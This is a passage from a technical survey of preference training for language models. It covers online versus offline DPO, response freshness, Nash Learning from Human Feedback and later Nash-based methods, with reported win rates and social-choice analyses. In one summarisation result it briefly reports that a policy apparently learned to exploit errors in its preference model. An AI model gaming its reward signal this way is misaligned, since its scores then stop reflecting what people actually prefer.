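They propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to search all possible policies directly for one that writes good summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones did, which supports this explanation.

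The theory also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which are very easy to write, and the online gain shrank to about one percentage point. The gain vanished when they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts words that match a human-written summary in the same order. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. These are good tests because the theory could have failed them, but both come from one summarisation task with Pythia models, and two-word summaries differ from normal ones in many ways besides difficulty.

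Their online arm was also less online than its name suggests, because each experiment used only one round of sampling. When the responses were sampled from the starting policy, this was offline training by the May 2024 definition, with labels from a reward model. If the original comparisons also came from the starting policy, this round did no better than offline DPO. A round that began from the DPO-trained policy still improved results.

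Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the explicit preference model more directly. A separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than a DPO policy did when both used the same Pythia backbone and data. Unlike the preference model, the policy could memorise randomly flipped labels, which fits the idea that reward models learn simpler rules. Their method, DP3O, trains a policy offline on the preference model's probabilities as well as the original labels.

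Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, DP3O 68.0%, and three rounds of iterative DPO 72.7%. Using the preference model's probabilities thus closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, though its win rate was 4.7 points lower. DP3O took less time to train, 1.55 hours against 2.67. Relying on a preference model is risky when the preference labels are bad. With 45% of them flipped, iterative DPO got worse with each round and finished at 11%, while offline DPO reached 38%.

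The May 2024 shuffling test also suggests that the preference model does not fully explain the advantage of online training. A preference model had labeled the shuffled pairs too, yet the policies trained on them still performed worse than those trained online.

### How fresh the responses need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how up to date the model generating the training responses was, while keeping the source of the labels the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, and changed how often they updated that copy to match the policy. In the offline arm, the copy was never updated. They used maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and ordinary user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. They also included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning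 method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

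AlpacaEval tests instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the win rates here are adjusted for response length. Refreshing every ten updates gave nearly all the benefit of refreshing at every update. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough on maths (58.9%) but too unstable on user requests. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. Refreshing less often also makes online training more practical, because the model can generate many responses in parallel between refreshes.

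The offline arm had the same checker or reward model as the others, so the lack of one can't explain why it did worse. Fresh responses must matter in their own right, at least for this model. But the experiment doesn't settle the original puzzle, because the checker judges every new answer correctly and the reward model came from outside the experiment. In both cases, sampling could add information that a fixed set of comparisons lacks.

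The online and semi-online policies also became much less varied in their choice of words on maths, and Lanchantin and colleagues found no reliable way to prevent this.

### Online preference training in practice

Researchers were already running DPO in repeated rounds in 2023, and Shangmin Guo's online AI feedback appeared three months before the May 2024 study, so the study did not introduce online preference training. Its influence is easier to see in later research on what causes the gap between online and offline training. Song and colleagues cite its results as part of the motivation for their theory, and Swamy and colleagues begin their list of rival explanations with its conclusion about on-policy sampling. Zhang and colleagues credit it with testing several explanations but argue that it neglected the quality of the reward model.

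Open-source tools for online training followed. Hugging Face had an online DPO trainer in TRL by 2024, and Swamy and colleagues cite its documentation as one of several comparisons in which online training did better. Lanchantin and colleagues built their online DPO with fairseq2, another open-source library. Some large developers already trained online. Xu and colleagues observed in April 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude came from RLHF with a reward model and PPO, even while DPO was producing many of the best results on academic benchmarks.

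Much of the later move to online training came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to its success in training reasoning models, and DeepSeek used it at scale for its R1 model. Swamy and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 also learned through on-policy reinforcement learning. Checking a model's answer to a maths problem gives it new, correct information on each attempt, so developers had a good reason to train these models online whether or not offline preference training fell short. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments.

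## A Nash equilibrium as the goal of training: NLHF and its successors

IPO's ranking of responses can depend on which ones the dataset contains. Munos and colleagues avoid this by letting the opponent change along with the policy.

### The preference game

Two policies answer the same prompt. A preference model reads both answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Averaged over prompts and answers, this probability is the first player's payoff, and the second player receives the remainder. Training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

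$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Every policy ties with a copy of itself, so no policy can have a worst-case win rate above 50%. The solution has a worst-case win rate of exactly 50%, so no other policy beats it. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Each player also pays the usual KL penalty. Munos and colleagues proved that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

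$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)/\tau\big)$$

IPO's solution has the same form, except that it uses the win rate against the dataset's responses instead of the policy's own. In the circular case that led IPO to favour C, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, however often each appears in the data, provided the preference model is accurate. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model trained on limited data will still be more accurate on some responses than on others.

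They also show that reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when preferences are not circular. In their example, the Bradley-Terry model fits three responses exactly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, but a constraint makes the policy give the first response twice as often as the second. A mixture of those two has an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third, but the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The margin is tiny, so this matters more for the theory than in practice.

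The idea of such an equilibrium predates NLHF. Researchers had long studied dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. In 2023 Wang, Liu and Jin reduced learning a Nash equilibrium of human preferences to solving a special kind of two-player game. Without the KL penalty, the NLHF solution is also the outcome of a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984. Munos and colleagues mainly contributed a new algorithm and its application to language models. In January 2024, a month after NLHF appeared, Gokul Swamy and four co-authors published *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which pursues the same goal by rewarding each sample for beating other samples from the same policy.

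### Three groups of raters

Munos and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with an example of a population with three groups and three responses. Group A always prefers response 2 to response 1, group B always prefers 1 to 3, and group C always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. Group A makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and groups B and C make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

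At ε = 0.03, response 2 beats response 1 in 65% of comparisons, 1 beats 3 in 67%, and 3 beats 2 in 67%. Response 1 narrowly has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 51.1%. A reward model trained on data in which each pair appears equally often therefore gives response 1 the highest score, and a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty always produces it. The equilibrium policy produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. If ε falls slightly below zero, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

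A KL penalty reduces this contrast. Munos and colleagues later chose τ = 0.05 for their RLHF baseline. With that value and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would produce the three responses 54%, 16% and 30% of the time.

Munos and colleagues believe that the near-even mixture fits the diversity of the population better, though it wins only half its comparisons with a policy that always gives response 1. In those comparisons, group A prefers the mixture 67% of the time, group B prefers it 35% of the time, and group C is indifferent. The mixture's advantage is that no policy beats it more than half the time, whereas a policy that always gives response 1 loses 65% to 35% to one that always gives response 2.

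Whether that serves the raters better is a value judgement. A person who asks once sees one randomly chosen answer, not the mixture. Someone who thinks a widely used model should spread its answers over the reasonable alternatives will favour the equilibrium, while someone who cares more about consistency may not. Neither policy considers who is asking, and a model that took the user's group into account could satisfy all three groups.

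### How Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium

Older methods for solving such games often converge only on average: the latest policy keeps circling the equilibrium, and only the mixture of all past policies settles down. Storing and sampling from many past language models is expensive. Munos and colleagues therefore designed Nash-MD (for "mirror descent", a family of optimisation methods) so that the latest policy itself converges. With η as the step size, each update has three steps:

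1. Form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Work out how often each response beats responses drawn from m.
3. Set the next policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y beats m)).

The update raises the probability of responses that beat those from the mixture, while keeping the new policy close to the mixture. Ordinary mirror descent also keeps the new policy close to the mixture but measures win rates against the current policy.

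If the policy stores a separate probability for every response (the "tabular" case) and η shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, but it is large when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value in the paper's experiments, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates and takes about 125,000 updates to reach 1. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

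The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, also departs from the theorem in several ways. It takes one gradient step instead of solving for the best next policy. It keeps the reference policy's weight in the mixture fixed, although in the theorem this weight starts at 100% and drops to 2% within 100 updates. It mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, because sampling from the true mixture would require a sum over every possible response.

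The token-level mixture can differ noticeably from the true one. Suppose both models assign a high probability to the same first word but favor different continuations. The true mixture gives that word less weight than the token-level mixture does, because few complete responses that begin with it are likely under both models. The token-level mixture chooses the word without accounting for what follows. Munos and colleagues left the size of this error to future work.

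Calandriello and colleagues later worked out that when training with a fixed weight settles, the mixture, rather than the policy itself, is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger KL penalty. For a weight of 0.125, the penalty is 14% stronger, so this particular discrepancy is small.

### Online IPO and self-play

A March 2024 paper by Calandriello and colleagues connects this game to online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. They proved that online IPO's expected gradient equals, up to a constant factor, that of self-play in the KL-penalised game, where a policy is trained against a copy of itself. So if online IPO converges, it converges to the Nash equilibrium.

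The squared loss makes this possible because its gradient is linear in the preference probability, so averaging over opponents sampled from the policy turns that probability into the response's win rate against the policy. DPO's logistic loss doesn't have this property. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, 80% of people prefer the first, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. The equilibrium policy gives the first response 57% of the time, whereas online DPO settles at 80%. With two responses, the methods agree only when people are evenly split. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is for the offline version.

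A common objection to NLHF is that the KL penalty changes the equilibrium, as the same example shows. With no penalty, the equilibrium policy would always give the preferred response. At τ = 0.1 it does so 95% of the time, so the difference can be small, but a strong penalty leaves the policy far from an equilibrium of people's actual preferences. The usual defence is that the preference model is unreliable far from the reference policy, so its unpenalised equilibrium might not reflect those preferences either.

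Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which samples both responses from Nash-MD's mixture. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG when both use the same mixture weight, but the two algorithms move toward it differently.

### Two experiments on summarisation

Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model as the training signal, and had PaLM 2 compare the results. PaLM 2 preferred Nash-MD with a mixture weight of 0.125 to the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with RLHF. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy won just 14.8%, and it even beat the reference policy less often than the other methods did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit errors in the preference model.

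"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" states that its experiment was not meant to show that one method is superior. RLHF trained with a reward model and NLHF with a preference model, which was slightly more accurate (about 78% against 76%). That difference can't explain the gap between Nash-MD and self-play, which both used the preference model. Some of that gap might be due to chance. Nash-MD's win rates against RLHF were 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1% for mixture weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, an uneven pattern that suggests results vary between training runs. The reported margin of error, about 2 points, covers only the sampling of summaries.

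The second experiment used news articles as prompts and repeated each method with three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time and Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD were too close to rank. Online IPO also beat the reinforcement-learning baseline 79.1% of the time, but that comparison is less fair because Calandriello and colleagues fixed the baseline after 10,000 training steps. For every other method, they then chose the settings and stopping point that did best against that baseline over up to 30,000 steps.

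Nash-MD beat self-play in the earlier experiment, but online IPO then beat Nash-MD, which is surprising because online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play. Online IPO may have done better because it learns from both responses in each pair, which can make its gradient estimates less noisy. Tuning may also be a reason, as Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their NLHF algorithms and suggest that this explains some of the disagreement. The details of training seem to have mattered more than the choice of equilibrium. Both experiments covered only summarisation, with 770-million-parameter policies and another model as the judge, and neither shows that circular preferences contributed to the gains.

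### What later methods kept and changed

Later researchers mostly kept NLHF's game but replaced its algorithm, Nash-MD. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge estimates how often each one wins, and a DPO-style loss trains the next policy on pairs with a clear winner. This avoids policy gradients and Nash-MD's token-level mixture.

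*Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPPO; Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also trains in rounds but fits each response separately. The log of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities should be proportional to the amount by which its win rate against the old policy exceeds one half. A response that wins more than half the time thus gains probability in absolute terms, which DPO does not ensure. SPPO measures movement from the previous policy, not from the original reference.

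Both methods need a win rate for every response, which takes many evaluations with a pairwise model. A reward model can score eight responses in eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), published at ICLR 2025, avoids the extra evaluations because, like online IPO, it needs only one comparison for each pair of responses it trains on. It keeps IPO's squared loss and fixed target, as well as the penalty for moving away from the original reference, but it measures the log-ratio gap relative to a mixture of that reference and the previous policy. Of these successors, INPO is the closest to the two papers that Guo co-wrote.

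*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the objection about the penalised equilibrium by keeping a KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. The penalty then stabilises each stage of training without permanently pulling the policy back to its starting point, and in theory the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game. However, nothing then keeps the policy near the original model, where the preference model is most reliable.

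Nash Prox comes from *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose authors include Calandriello and Valko but not Guo. The paper partly closes the gap between tabular proofs and real models by analyzing policies with shared parameters. It shows that self-play, and therefore online IPO, can converge, but that its stability may be limited. Nash Prox keeps the self-play update and adds a pull toward a recent copy of the policy, which makes each stage of the game easier to solve. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves that the latest policy of a mirror-descent method converges in the NLHF game if the step size is chosen carefully.

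Work on the equilibrium continued through 2026. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash training to diffusion models, which generate images, and describes a related method that extends the game from two players to many. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents NLHF as one of its standard protocols. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) reports an empirical study of Direct Nash Optimization.

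Their influence on practice is harder to find. Hugging Face added a Nash-MD trainer to TRL in 2024, but by the end of 2025 had moved it to the library's experimental section, where features can change or disappear without notice. The trainer accepts an ordinary reward model in place of a judge that compares pairs, but a reward model can't represent the circular preferences that motivated NLHF. There is little public evidence that developers have used the trainer for models they released.

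### Is the equilibrium a good way to combine preferences?

The strongest theoretical support for NLHF comes from research on voting. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how satisfied users are on average when they want different things. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes noisy choices that follow a personal Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

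Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care. NLHF has the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. If users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34, so it delivers at least about 43% of the best achievable average utility. RLHF and DPO have higher worst-case distortion, which can grow exponentially under a KL constraint as users' choices become less noisy.

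Gölz and colleagues explain the difference with an example. Most users love response c, slightly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons in the data involve c, so the reward model effectively ranks a and b by how often each beats c, and the minority can push b ahead of a. If the KL constraint keeps the policy from giving c very often, RLHF chooses b, which almost nobody wants. A preference model learns the comparison between a and b directly.

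The guarantee also covers NLHF with a KL penalty, as long as its policy is compared only with policies no farther from the reference policy. This partly answers the objection that the penalty changes the equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't extend to offline IPO, which picks the same response as RLHF when there is no penalty. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the training data and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They analyse each prompt separately, so their results don't cover how well a model generalises from one prompt to another.

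High average utility can coexist with unfairness to a minority. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mixed assessment of NLHF. Without a KL penalty, NLHF always gives the response that beats every other in majority comparisons, if one exists. Otherwise, it mixes responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (a 2025 paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) had already established both properties, and Shi and colleagues show that they also hold for many other payoffs. The first property holds even if the preference model misjudges the size of a majority, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers.

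The same properties mean that NLHF often preserves no diversity. Whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds with no ties, some response beats all the others, and the unpenalised equilibrium gives only that one. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, it never gives the answer the other 49% prefer. Some researchers would rather have the policy match the population and give the answers 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues proved that, without a KL penalty, no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can guarantee this as the unique equilibrium. Adding a penalty would keep some of the reference policy's variety, but that variety needn't match people's preferences.

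Shi and colleagues also point out that the theory requires the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A to add up to one, but several preference models used in practice, including the one in the NLHF paper, don't guarantee this. A policy trained with such a model may give responses from outside the Smith set. Developers could fix this by evaluating each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which would double the number of evaluations.
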